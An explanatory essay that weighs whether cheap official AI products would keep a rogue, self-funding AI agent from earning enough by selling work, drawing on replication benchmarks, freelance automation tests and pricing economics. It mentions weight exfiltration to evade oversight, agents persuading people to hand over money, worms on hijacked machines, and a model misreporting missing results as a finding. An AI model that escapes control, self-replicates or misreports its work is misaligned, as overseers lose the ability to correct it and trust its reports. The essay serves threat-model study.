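# Competition from AI developers' own products as a limit on a rogue agent's labor earnings

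## The argument and its premises

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to browse the web, write and run code, and operate online services over many steps with little supervision. Its owner normally pays for the hardware it runs on. A rogue agent is an AI agent that no person or organization controls and that has to obtain its own computing power. One way it might pay for this is by selling work over the internet. According to one argument, it would earn very little that way, because anyone who wants work done by an AI can buy it cheaply and safely from the companies that develop AI.

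Safety researchers discuss rogue agents under the term "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it for scenarios in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, and lists "autonomously earning or seizing financial and computing resources" among the relevant capabilities. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts such activity into four types: breaking into other people's computers, breaking out of containment, full escape, and infiltration as an insider. The first two have already happened, while the others remain hypothetical. A rogue agent that covers its own costs would be a case of full escape.

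An agent could end up outside human control in more than one way. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on how the law could tell one AI agent from another, describes weight exfiltration, in which a misaligned AI evades oversight by copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to the internet. People could also release an agent deliberately. In *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), Qu, Zhao and colleagues suggest that some developers may release agents with their own wallets as open-ended experiments, much as the first Bitcoin software began.

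### Why a rogue agent would need income

A model's weights do nothing until they run on suitable chips, and chips cost money by the hour. Qu and colleagues write the resulting condition as an inequality. An agent funds itself when its expected revenue over some period, say a week, at least equals its operating cost over the same period:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The terms on the right are the cost of running the model, of outside tools, of servers and storage, of payment fees, and of failed attempts that the agent has to repeat.

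The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also treats obtaining money or computing as a basic requirement. Its 2025 set of tests, *RepliBench*, divides autonomous replication into four capabilities: obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new machines, obtaining the resources to run them, and keeping control of the machines afterwards. The models of that time were already good at navigating computing providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They also had some success at getting money without working for it, by persuading simulated people to give it to them.

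The ability to spend money is easily confused with the ability to earn it. A cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent receive and spend money without a bank, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to pay the agent. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes access to cryptocurrency as "virtually synonymous" with the ability to gain resources. It treats self-replication as a separate capability, for which an agent could use cryptocurrency to buy virtual machines and install copies of itself on them.

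Some developers design agents to need income. According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, an open-source template called the Automaton checks its wallet balance alongside its tasks, economizes when the balance runs low and stops when it reaches zero. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, ran six agents on a similar principle for about twelve weeks. Early on, one agent woke every five minutes, at a few cents a time, and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. On a fixed starting balance of $600, no agent earned enough to keep going before the money ran out, and the researchers then put them on an allowance of $15 a day. The first outside income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent had compiled.

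OpenLife is weak evidence for the argument about competition, though. Masumori and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the agents' poor mechanisms for sustained work and partly to an internet designed for humans, where every sign-up requires phone verification and CAPTCHAs. Most of the agents' schemes failed well before any client could compare their price with a developer's. The agents also weren't rogue, since people created their accounts and could halt the agents at any time.

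### Why paid work looks like the obvious source

Online work needs no body and often no meetings, and AI agents can already do some of it. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. In the 2025 results they cite, a leading agent met that standard on only 2.5 percent of projects, though agents already did well on narrower tasks such as writing code. They also mention a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week.

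A rogue agent's potential earnings look large when estimated from human wages. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 to clean up and chart a company's sales records, and a model can do the job with $6 of computing. An agent that charged $100 would seem to make a profit of $94.

The freelancer is no longer the client's best alternative to hiring a rogue agent, because the client can buy the same $6 of computing as a product from a company that provides support. Economists call the best alternative to a deal the outside option, and it caps what a seller can charge. Better models make a rogue agent more capable of the work, but they also reduce clients' need to hire it.

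### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument concerns labor earnings, meaning money that clients pay for work or services delivered. It leaves aside theft, fraud, gifts and investment gains. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. Clients can buy the same capability from AI developers. What they buy is an official product: an API (a connection through which a client's software sends requests to a model for a fee), a subscription or an agent that a developer or its licensed partner sells openly.
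2. Competition pushes the price of official products toward compute cost, which is what it costs to run the model for the job at the market rental price of the hardware.
3. The rogue agent's own costs are no lower.
4. At equal prices, clients prefer a seller they can identify.

According to the argument, a rogue agent's margin on ordinary work is therefore thin or negative. The margin is the price the agent receives for a job minus everything it spends to win and deliver it.

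Each premise rules out a different way for the agent to earn enough to keep running. If developers did not sell the capability, the agent could charge close to a human wage. If they sold it at many times its compute cost, the agent could undercut them and still earn a good profit. If the agent had unusually cheap computing, it could cover its costs at prices that would lose other sellers money. Without the fourth premise, that buyers prefer identifiable sellers, an agent with the same costs as the developers could match the official price and break even, which is enough to keep running. Because of that preference, it has to charge less than the official price and so runs at a loss.

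### How the argument appeared in 2026

Two exchanges on the forum LessWrong put the case in a few lines each, and they lean on different premises.

The first is a reply to *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a post that starts from the opposite assumption. The post describes a hypothetical open-source agent "good enough to cover its own compute costs and turn a modest profit" when someone gives it internet access and tells it to make money. People would then launch such agents in huge numbers, the more successful ones would replicate, and natural selection would take over. The post gives about a 35 percent chance of something vaguely like this happening within a few years. According to the post, the required agent would be only slightly better than the best models then on sale, which lacked reliability over long tasks and the ability to set goals.

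The reply objects that "labor's value is relative, not absolute". Even if the open-source model were the best on the market, it argues, independent copies would compete with copies owned by companies, which would have economies of scale in computing, storage and electricity as well as existing business connections. Any firm could start a new worker for less than the lone agent spends to keep itself running. This is mainly a stronger form of the third premise, because the reply claims that the agent's costs are higher than a firm's, while the argument needs only that they be no lower. The point about business connections is close to the fourth premise. The reply also extends its reasoning beyond labor earnings to crime, where cartels and intelligence agencies would have the advantages of scale.

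Other replies in the thread, none of which gave figures, were less sure of the outcome. One commenter hoped that margins would narrow quickly if everyone launched such agents. Another pointed out that the best models are expensive to run, so running many copies makes sense only if each earns more than it spends. A third observed that a worm running an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on hijacked machines would give the advantage back to the agent.

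The second exchange is mainly about capability. A commenter doubted that AIs would soon maintain themselves across the internet, for "mundane economic reasons". Hosting Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, is technically difficult, and expensive without economies of scale, and the leading models keep getting larger. The commenter compared the agent to people who hope for passive income from AI, who have the same tools as countless better-funded organizations and rarely get rich. Someone replied that future models would surely become cheaper and more efficient. The commenter answered that what mattered was relative capability. A person in 2011 with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could probably have become a millionaire, because the nearest competitors were primitive text generators. A business that relied on GPT-3 today would lose to people with the same idea and a current model.

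The GPT-3 example is good because the model is the same in both years and only the client's alternatives differ. It also shows where the argument could fail, since an agent that offered something clients could not buy elsewhere would be in the same position as the person in 2011.

### The margin as a sum

All of this fits into one line of accounting:

M = A + T + Q − D − C

M is the agent's margin on a job at the highest price the client would accept. The other letters have these meanings:

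| Letter | Meaning | What decides its size |
|---|---|---|
| A | The client's price for the official product | What developers sell, and whether competition keeps its price near compute cost |
| T | The value of the surrounding work the client is spared: specifying the task, supplying context, checking the output, connecting it to the client's systems and answering for it | How much of the job lies outside the model, and who else offers to do that part |
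| Q | The value of anything the official product lacks | Whether the agent has abilities or services that developers do not sell, from tasks they refuse to a copy of its own weights |
| D | The anonymity discount: how much less the client will pay a seller who cannot be identified, sued or relied on to exist next month | What can go wrong for the client, and whether escrow or a track record reduces the risk |
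| C | The agent's cost of winning and delivering the job | What a lone agent pays for hardware, and how much of the time that hardware does useful work |

The formula comes from comparing the client's two options. Let V be the value of the finished job to the client. With the official product, the client pays A and does the surrounding work, T, so the gain is V − A − T. With the rogue agent, the client pays P and gets V plus any extra Q, less the discount D, so the gain is V + Q − D − P. The client accepts the agent's offer if the second gain is at least as large as the first, so the highest price the client will accept is A + T + Q − D. Subtracting the agent's cost from that price gives M. V cancels out, so a job's value to the client does not by itself make the job profitable for the agent.

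Now put in the premises. If the agent offers nothing the product lacks, Q is zero. If competition has brought A down to compute cost and the agent's cost is the same, then C equals A and those two terms cancel. What remains is:

M = T − D

In the example of the sales records, A and C are both $6. Suppose the client would otherwise spend an hour, worth $30, preparing the files and checking the charts, and the agent takes over all of it. If the client marks the offer down by $20 for the risk that an unknown seller leaks the records or disappears with the deposit, the highest acceptable price is $16 and the agent keeps $10. If the client marks it down by $45, they would refuse the work even for free.

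The four premises therefore do not quite establish that the margin is thin or negative. They imply that it is at most T − D, and the fourth premise is only that D is greater than zero. The conclusion also requires that the surrounding work be worth little more to the client (T) than the anonymity discount (D). That seems plausible for a quick translation or a short script, but it needs a separate argument for jobs where most of the labor is the surrounding work rather than what the model does.

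The simple version is more favorable to the agent than it looks. Taking over the surrounding work also uses computing, so an agent that does it will usually have a C above A. M is an upper limit, because an identified business that does the same surrounding work with an official product gives the client a better alternative than the product alone, and the agent has to beat that business too. Q can also be negative, because an agent running a model weaker than the ones on sale has to charge less to make up for it, as the GPT-3 business does today.

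Qu and colleagues answer the objection that economic self-sufficiency is too hard for an agent by arguing that it need not be general or continuous, since an agent could profit in a few narrow kinds of work or for part of the time, and that falling costs will widen the range. The formula supports the first point, because M can be positive for some jobs while it is negative for most. The second point holds less well once clients can buy the same models, because cheaper computing lowers A along with C and leaves T − D unchanged. Cheaper computing would still help an agent that already had a few profitable jobs, since it would need fewer of them to pay for the hours in between.

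## What a client can buy from AI developers instead

Someone who needs a job done can hire a freelancer, give it to an employee, buy an AI product and do the rest in-house, or go without. When they deal with a particular seller, their outside option is the best of the other choices. In the sales records example, the official product costs $6 and takes an hour of the client's time, worth $30. No seller can therefore charge more than $36, including the freelancer who used to charge $200.

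The $36 assumes that the product works. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability p. The client pays A for an attempt, spends k on checking the result, and hires a freelancer at price H if the result is unusable. The expected cost of trying the product first is:

A + k + (1 − p)H

With A = $6, k = $20, H = $200 and a 40 percent chance of success, this comes to $146, which is still less than paying $200 straight away. A seller whose work was certain to be good could charge up to $146.

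A rogue agent running the same model could not charge that much, because it would fail just as often. Its client would still have to check the work and would need the freelancer six times out of ten. The agent could therefore charge at most $6 per attempt, the price of the official product. If it asked for payment only when the client accepted the work, it could charge A/p, or $15, but it would collect that on four jobs in ten, averaging $6 per attempt.

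### Official products and their prices

AI developers sell their models mainly through an API, a subscription or a hosted agent. They charge API customers for each token the model reads or writes. A token is a fragment of text about four characters long. The table gives prices per million tokens from Anthropic's *Pricing* and from OpenAI's price list for its GPT-6 models, which came out in September 2026. The last column shows the cost of a short coding session in which the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000.

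| Model | Developer | Reading | Writing | Short coding session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 | $40 | $1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4 | $20 | $0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | $0.10 | $0.50 | about $0.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $10 | $50 | $1.25 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $2 | $10 | $0.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 | about $0.01 |

Both companies charge half as much for work that can wait in a queue. Haiku and the OpenAI models cost more when the prompt is very long.

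These prices have been falling. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than Fable 5.1 did two months earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then its cheapest model, by 80 percent, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. The client's outside option depends only on what developers charge, even if they still make a healthy profit.

A subscription gives a person or team access for a fixed monthly fee, within usage limits. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model as available on all five paid plans, from Pro to Enterprise. However, Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), a French comparison from September, found that $20 a month did not buy normal use of either company's top model. Subscribers who stay within their limits still pay nothing extra for another job, so a seller of small jobs competes with a price of zero.

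With a hosted agent, the developer supplies the model and runs the software that carries out a task over many steps. Anthropic's version, Managed Agents, costs $0.08 for each hour the agent is working, plus tokens at the usual prices. The client pays this even when the result is useless. A few narrower services have prices closer to a price per finished result. OpenAI lists transcription at $0.0045 a minute, or 27 cents for an hour-long interview, and live translation at about $2 an hour.

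The products can also carry out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can fill in online forms, update customer records, and build a website and check that its features work. People hire remote assistants for these kinds of chores. The model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

### The cost of fixing a bug

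Anthropic's price list includes a worked example that resembles an ordinary bug fix. In a one-hour session, Opus 5.5 reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. The tokens cost $0.50 and the hosting $0.08, for a total of $0.58. Anthropic estimates that a 10-kilobyte web page takes 2,500 tokens, so 50,000 tokens is about 200 kilobytes of text, enough to read a small codebase once.

A real session could easily use more, because an agent normally sends everything so far back to the model at each step. Suppose the fix takes 40 steps and the accumulated text grows steadily to 100,000 tokens. The model then reads about 2 million tokens altogether, of which only 100,000 are new. Developers charge much less for text that the model has recently processed and that they have kept in a cache. Anthropic cut its price for cached text by 75 percent when it released Fable 5.1, a change that Axios' *Anthropic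 releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) expected to make long-running agents cheaper. With caching, the session costs:

| Item | Amount | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text, read and cached | 100,000 tokens | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Cached text, read again | 1,900,000 tokens | $0.38 | $0.38 |
| Text written | 30,000 tokens | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| Hosting | 1 hour | $0.08 | $0.08 |
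| Total | | $1.56 | $2.66 |

The freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60 on average, or about $22 an hour. At that rate, if a freelancer needs two hours to fix the bug, the client pays about $44. The client could run the more expensive model on the bug sixteen times for less than that.

A rogue agent has to compete with the price of the cheapest model that can do the job. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". A rogue agent that ran a top model on simple jobs would be paying for ability its clients didn't need, and it could not pass the cost on to them.

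### How much of the work the products can do

The low prices of AI developers' products limit what a rogue agent can charge only for jobs that those products can complete. The Remote Labor Index is the broadest test of which freelance jobs they can complete. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the marketplace Upwork, bought samples of their past work, and added some projects from other sources. After filtering, they kept 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

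Each project consists of a written brief and the files needed for the job, which the agent receives, and the professional's finished work. Trained evaluators compare the agent's output with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the agent's automation rate. The researchers first tried scoring against detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall below a professional standard.

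The top automation rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to only 4.17 percent by the middle of 2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*. Sehwag, one of the researchers behind the index, told the magazine that the agents could do parts of a task but could not reliably finish it. For example, an agent might draw an attractive window with the wrong dimensions, which no client would pay for.

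Scores then rose quickly. In the results Anthropic published with Fable 5.2 in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 percent, Opus 5.5 scored 21.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent. In thirteen months, the share of these projects that a client could hand to an official product rose from one in forty to two in five.

That share might be lower for freelance work in general, because the index leaves out projects that involve dealing with people. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) also points out that the index's tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. But the share might also be higher, because the index excludes back-end programming, which evaluators could not easily inspect in a browser, and programming is one of the things models do best.

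The research group Epoch AI ran a smaller and stricter test on its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers tried to hand over three tasks to AI agents, which failed all of them. Epoch then assembled a larger set of regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded models on the criteria it applies to employees. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

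Some of the failures were serious. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where a human designer had drawn a simple one. The models did better on clearly defined tasks. Fable 5.1 usually made a basic chart correctly on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

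Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, including the two that score highest on Epoch's own measure of model capabilities. Epoch's tasks come from a single research organization, so the results are weak evidence about freelance work in general. They are consistent, though, with the index's finding that official products still fail at much of what clients pay people to do.

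### Why the failures leave no opening

If a rogue agent runs a model that is also on sale, or an open-weight model weaker than the best products, it will generally fail on the same jobs as the official products. It is therefore unlikely to make a living on the jobs those products can't do. The products can limit the agent's earnings even if they are worse than human freelancers, as long as they match the agent.

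The Remote Labor Index includes a measure called autoflation that makes this easier to see. For each project, Mazeika and colleagues take the human price or the price of the cheapest AI that completes the project, whichever is lower. An AI that fails counts as infinitely expensive. Autoflation is the percentage by which this choice reduces the cost of the whole set:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the lower prices) / (sum of the human prices)

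For each project, the client's outside option is, in effect, the cheaper of the AI model and a human freelancer. Fable 5.2 can complete two-fifths of the projects, and on those the client's alternative costs only what the model costs to run. On the rest, the alternative is still a freelancer, so a seller who could do the work could charge close to a human wage. But a rogue agent running Fable 5.2 or a weaker model can do only the projects where the price has collapsed.

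A model that fails at a job once may succeed on another attempt, so a rogue agent will occasionally finish a job that the client tried and failed to do with an AI product. But the client can run the product again, or try another developer's model, for a few dollars. An agent could also use better tools and instructions than the client has, but it would then compete with every other business that sells them. Only an agent with a better model than any on sale could entirely avoid competition from products the client can buy.

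An AI developer's own product also has an advantage when the work is only partly correct. Hong and colleagues note that work meeting 65 percent of the criteria can be helpful, although a person still has to find and fix each mistake. A client with capable staff can buy the product, keep the good parts of its output and repair the rest. A freelance seller who delivered the same output as finished work would probably have it rejected and earn nothing, even though it had some value to the client.

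### What firms did with their freelance budgets

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), a study of company spending, offers some evidence of what clients actually did, which prices and test scores cannot show. It uses payment records from Ramp, an American company that manages other firms' expenses. The records cover spending on online labor marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, and on the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025.

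Stevens treated the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 as a shock that reached all firms at once but mattered more to those that relied on freelancers. The study measures a firm's exposure by the share of its spending that went to labor marketplaces before the release, and compares the most exposed quarter of firms with the least exposed. This is a difference-in-differences design, which in its simplest form is:

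effect = (change at the most exposed firms) − (change at the least exposed firms)

Anything that affected both groups equally, such as general enthusiasm for AI or a slow economy, cancels out. The paper dates ChatGPT's release to October 2022, a month too early, but both months fall in the same quarter of the data.

By the third quarter of 2025, AI developers' share of spending had risen by 0.8 percentage points more at the most exposed firms than at the least exposed, while spending on freelancers had fallen significantly. From these changes, Stevens estimated that each $1 cut from freelance spending came with about $0.03 of additional AI spending. *AI's first substitution*, a summary by Ramp's lead economist, gives a figure of $0.30 for the middle group. At these two ratios, the AI alternative to a $200 job would cost $6 and $60, respectively. More than half of the businesses that used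 freelancers in 2022 had stopped entirely.

The size of the saving is uncertain because the study's own figures are inconsistent. Spending $0.03 in place of $1 is a 33-fold saving, but Stevens gives 20 to 25 times and Ramp "roughly 25x". Rounding does not explain the gap, since a 25-fold saving would require spending $0.04. The AI share rose by 0.8 points while the freelance share fell by about 15 points, which implies a saving of about 19 times. In the middle group, the saving is only about threefold.

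The study has other weaknesses, and most of them make AI look cheaper than it was. The most exposed firms may have begun cutting freelance spending before ChatGPT appeared, in which case AI did not cause all of the drop. Firms that happened to have a big freelance project in the earlier period would also have spent less later even without AI. The study leaves out spending on AI from Google or from companies that build on other developers' models. It also leaves out the time employees spend writing prompts and checking results, so Stevens measured A in the margin formula, while the client's alternative costs A + T. Employee time matters a great deal on small jobs. If the AI costs $6 and an employee spends $30 worth of time on a job that used to cost $200, the saving is less than sixfold.

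Across all firms, marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the AI developers' share rose from zero to nearly 3 percent. AI spending therefore grew by more than five times as much as freelance spending shrank, so most of it must have gone to uses other than replacing freelancers. The comparison between groups leaves out any AI spending they had in common. If a firm replaced a freelancer with a subscription it would have bought anyway, the replacement looks free. This understates what AI costs the firm, but it fairly describes the choice facing a manager who already has the subscription and is considering an offer from an outside seller.

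Freelance marketplaces are a small and unusual part of the labor market, dominated by short contracts with individuals, so *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns against generalizing from them to other work. This limitation is less of a problem here, because a rogue agent would most likely be trying to win such contracts.

Stevens's data end just before Mazeika and colleagues published their finding that the best agent could complete only 2.5 percent of freelance projects. Firms were therefore cutting their freelance budgets when no official product could do most such projects unaided. To the extent that AI caused the cuts, firms were probably using it instead of freelancers for smaller tasks, such as blog posts and logos, or having employees finish what the model had started. If so, official products would hold down a rogue agent's prices on many jobs that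 those products cannot complete by themselves, provided the client has an employee with the time and skill to do the rest.

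## Whether competition pushes the price of AI work down to the cost of compute

In the sales records example, $6 is both the price of the official product and the cost of running the model. The argument's second premise is that competition keeps these two figures close together. If the price were well above the cost, a rogue agent with the same costs could undercut the developer and still make money.

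### Why two sellers can be enough

In 1883, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described how competition can push prices down to cost. Suppose two companies sell identical AI work, each can serve every client, and each spends $6 on a job. Clients buy from whichever is cheaper. If both charge $10, they share the market and make $4 a job. Either could charge $9.99 and take all the clients, which would nearly double its profit. The other would then have the same reason to charge $9.98. This continues until both charge $6, their marginal cost (the cost of doing one more job), because they would lose money at any lower price.

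Sellers' costs may differ. If one developer can do the job for $4, another for $6 and a rogue agent for $7, the first developer charges just under $6 and wins all the work. It makes a profit of almost $2 a job, and the agent earns nothing. A price above the cheapest seller's cost therefore helps the agent only if it is also above the agent's own cost.

Bertrand's result requires that each seller can serve the whole market. In 1897 the Irish economist Francis Edgeworth worked out what happens when capacity is limited. Suppose 100 clients will each pay up to $30 for a job that costs $6 to run, and each of the two companies has enough hardware for 60 jobs. If both charge $6, neither makes a profit. If one raises its price to $30, the other can still serve only 60 clients, so the remaining 40 pay $30 and the first company makes 40 × $24 = $960. The other can then charge just under $30 and sell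 all 60 of its jobs, and the two undercut each other from there. At $22, selling 60 jobs earns only 60 × $16 = $960, so one of them does as well by going back to $30. The price keeps moving between $22 and $30, well above the $6 cost.

Companies also decide how much hardware to have. In a 1983 model by the economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman, two firms first build capacity and then compete on price. Each builds less than it would need to serve everyone willing to buy at cost, because spare capacity would start a price war, so the price settles above cost. The size of the markup depends on which clients the cheaper seller serves before it runs out of capacity.

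AI developers also commit to computing capacity years before they know what they will be able to charge. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examines seven large contracts totaling $630 billion, of which Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 percent. Prices can stay above cost while demand exceeds this capacity. If demand falls short, developers will still have to pay for the hardware, so they will gain by selling its output at almost any price.

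Bertrand also assumed that clients see no difference between the sellers and can switch freely. If code from one developer's model needs $3 less repair than code from another's, the first developer can charge $3 more. A client who would have to rewrite instructions and retrain staff to switch suppliers will also pay extra to stay, so sellers often offer new customers a discount that they hope to recover once the customers have settled in. A rogue agent gains little from either markup, because it can't charge for a strength its model lacks, and as a newcomer it would have to compensate clients for the trouble of switching.

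### Two meanings of compute cost

The cost of compute can mean either the cost of building, housing and powering the hardware or the market price of renting it. The two are close when hardware is plentiful, because owners compete for customers. When demand grows faster than new data centers can open, rents rise while production costs stay the same.

Suppose a job needs one hour on a machine that costs its owner $2 an hour. If the machine rents for $2, competition between sellers pushes the price of the job toward $2. If a shortage raises the rent to $6, the job costs $6, but a seller who rents the machine still earns nothing after paying the rent, because the extra $4 goes to the machine's owner. An agent that owned the machine would collect the $4, but as a return on property rather than as labor earnings, since it could collect the same amount by renting the machine out and doing no work.

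The second premise therefore requires only that the price of AI work stay close to the market rent of the hardware, whether that rent is high or low.

Computing was scarce in 2026. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly use of OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to hundreds of models through one account, grew from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. Anthropic told investors that $5 billion of the computing it used in the third quarter came under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. That was about half of its bill for computing and infrastructure, which *Anthropic*, a profile by the investor research firm Sacra, puts at $9.9 billion.

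The same hour of computing can thus cost two buyers very different amounts, depending on when they signed their contracts and for how long. A developer with old, cheap contracts can sell work for less than a newcomer would pay for the hardware alone. The developer may prefer to charge as much as customers will pay, but a newcomer that rents by the hour can't rely on that.

### The theory that pay converges on compute cost

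Some economists have applied similar reasoning to the whole labor market. If a machine can do a job, no employer needs to pay a person more than the machine costs.

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is about emulations, which are scanned human brains running as software. Hanson assumes that emulations can do nearly all the work people do, that copying one costs very little, that at least some will accept low pay, and that the markets for labor and hardware are competitive. If an emulation earned more than its hardware cost, making another copy would be profitable, so copies would multiply until pay fell to about the cost of running one more.

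In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) assume that human work consists of small, unchanging tasks that differ in how much computing they require. As computing becomes cheaper, machines take over more complex tasks. Wages first rise, because people concentrate on the remaining tasks and machines make that work more valuable, and later fall. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually do all of them and wages collapse. If there is no limit and automation is slow enough, wages can instead keep rising. Even then, pay for the tasks machines have already taken over follows the cost of computing.

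Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives the most explicit version. In the long run, wages converge to the "opportunity cost" of the computing that would reproduce a person's work, meaning what that computing could earn in its best other use. In the model, Restrepo writes the amount of each kind of work, ω, as:

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

L is the work people do, Q is the computing assigned to the task, and α is how much computing replaces one unit of human work. Because the two sources simply add up, an extra hour of human work frees α units of computing for something else. If a unit of computing is worth r elsewhere, the pay for that hour is:

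w(ω) = α(ω) × r

Pay can converge on the cost of compute without collapsing, because it rises if compute becomes more valuable. If three machine-hours replace one human hour and a machine-hour is worth $2, the person earns $6 an hour. If a machine-hour comes to be worth $20, the person earns $60. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) notes that in Restrepo's model people's total wages end up at least as high as before, although their share of the economy's income shrinks toward zero.

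A rogue agent would not keep those wages. A person who earns $60 an hour keeps it, because a human brain needs no rented hardware. An agent doing the same work would also receive $60 but spend all of it on the three machine-hours. Hanson's emulations are in the same position, and they survive because competition stops pushing their pay down when it just covers their hardware. So if competition only pushes pay down to the cost of compute, an agent with ordinary costs and ordinary clients would break even.

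The models leave out much of what matters for one seller. Adding L and Q/α assumes that clients do not care who does the work or how they will check it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the bottleneck is instead the cost of having people verify what machines produce. In the formula for the agent's margin, this cost is part of T, the surrounding work, and it can keep the price of finished work well above the price of compute. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that tasks involving movement and perception may need so much compute that people continue to do them, which matters less for work sold online. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo, describe the results as predictions about a world with "abundant computing resources". Compute was not abundant in 2026, when Anthropic was paying a premium for computers at short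 notice.

### Cheap models

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compiles 62 price records for well-known models from 2020 to 2026 and the March 2026 prices of 318 models on OpenRouter. The price of a million input tokens fell 600-fold, from $60 for OpenAI's GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much better model, in February 2025.

The 600-fold figure compares the best model of 2020 with a budget model of 2025. It implies that prices halved every six months, which is faster than any of the trends Du found within a price range:

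| Price range (per million input tokens) | Time for the price to halve | Share of price variation the trend explains |
|---|---|---|
| Economy, under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Middle, $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship, over $5 | 3.59 years | 3% |

The flagship trend explains so little of the variation that its halving time means almost nothing. Sorting models by price also distorts the comparison. A flagship model whose price drops from $6 to $4 leaves the flagship group, so the group's average cannot reflect the full fall. Du gives GPT-4 as an example of a flagship but also starts the middle group's price history with it, at $30. List prices still show the contrast between cheap and expensive models. The price of OpenAI's top model fell only threefold, from $30 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $10 for GPT-6 Astra in the autumn of 2026, while the price of a given level of ability fell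 much further.

Falling prices alone do not prove that competition has brought price down to cost, because cost may have fallen just as fast. Du attributes nearly all of the decline to better software and model design and almost none to cheaper chips. But the software share is whatever the measured inputs do not explain, so it could also include shrinking profit margins.

The timing offers some evidence of competition. Du's statistical test places the sharpest change in the price trend in May 2024, though the p-value of 0.005 overstates the strength of this result because Du tried every possible date and kept the one with the strongest result. That month OpenAI offered GPT-4's level of performance for $5 instead of $30, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini followed two months later at $0.15, which looks a lot like Bertrand's undercutting.

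The market also became less concentrated. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage shares, which reaches 10,000 when one firm sells everything. Du's index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, roughly the change from two equal firms to five. OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent. Du calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated", but under the 2023 US merger guidelines, any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

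In Bertrand's model this change would make no difference, since two sellers are enough. It does matter in the older model that the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, in which firms choose how much to produce. Kreps and Scheinkman's two firms end up with the same prices as Cournot's. The average markup, as a share of the price, is:

(price − marginal cost) / price = H/ε

H is the concentration index divided by 10,000, and ε is the percentage by which total use falls when all prices rise by 1 percent. If ε is 1, Du's figures imply that the average markup fell from 46 to 21 percent of the price. Nobody knows ε precisely, and if it is 2, both markups would be half as large.

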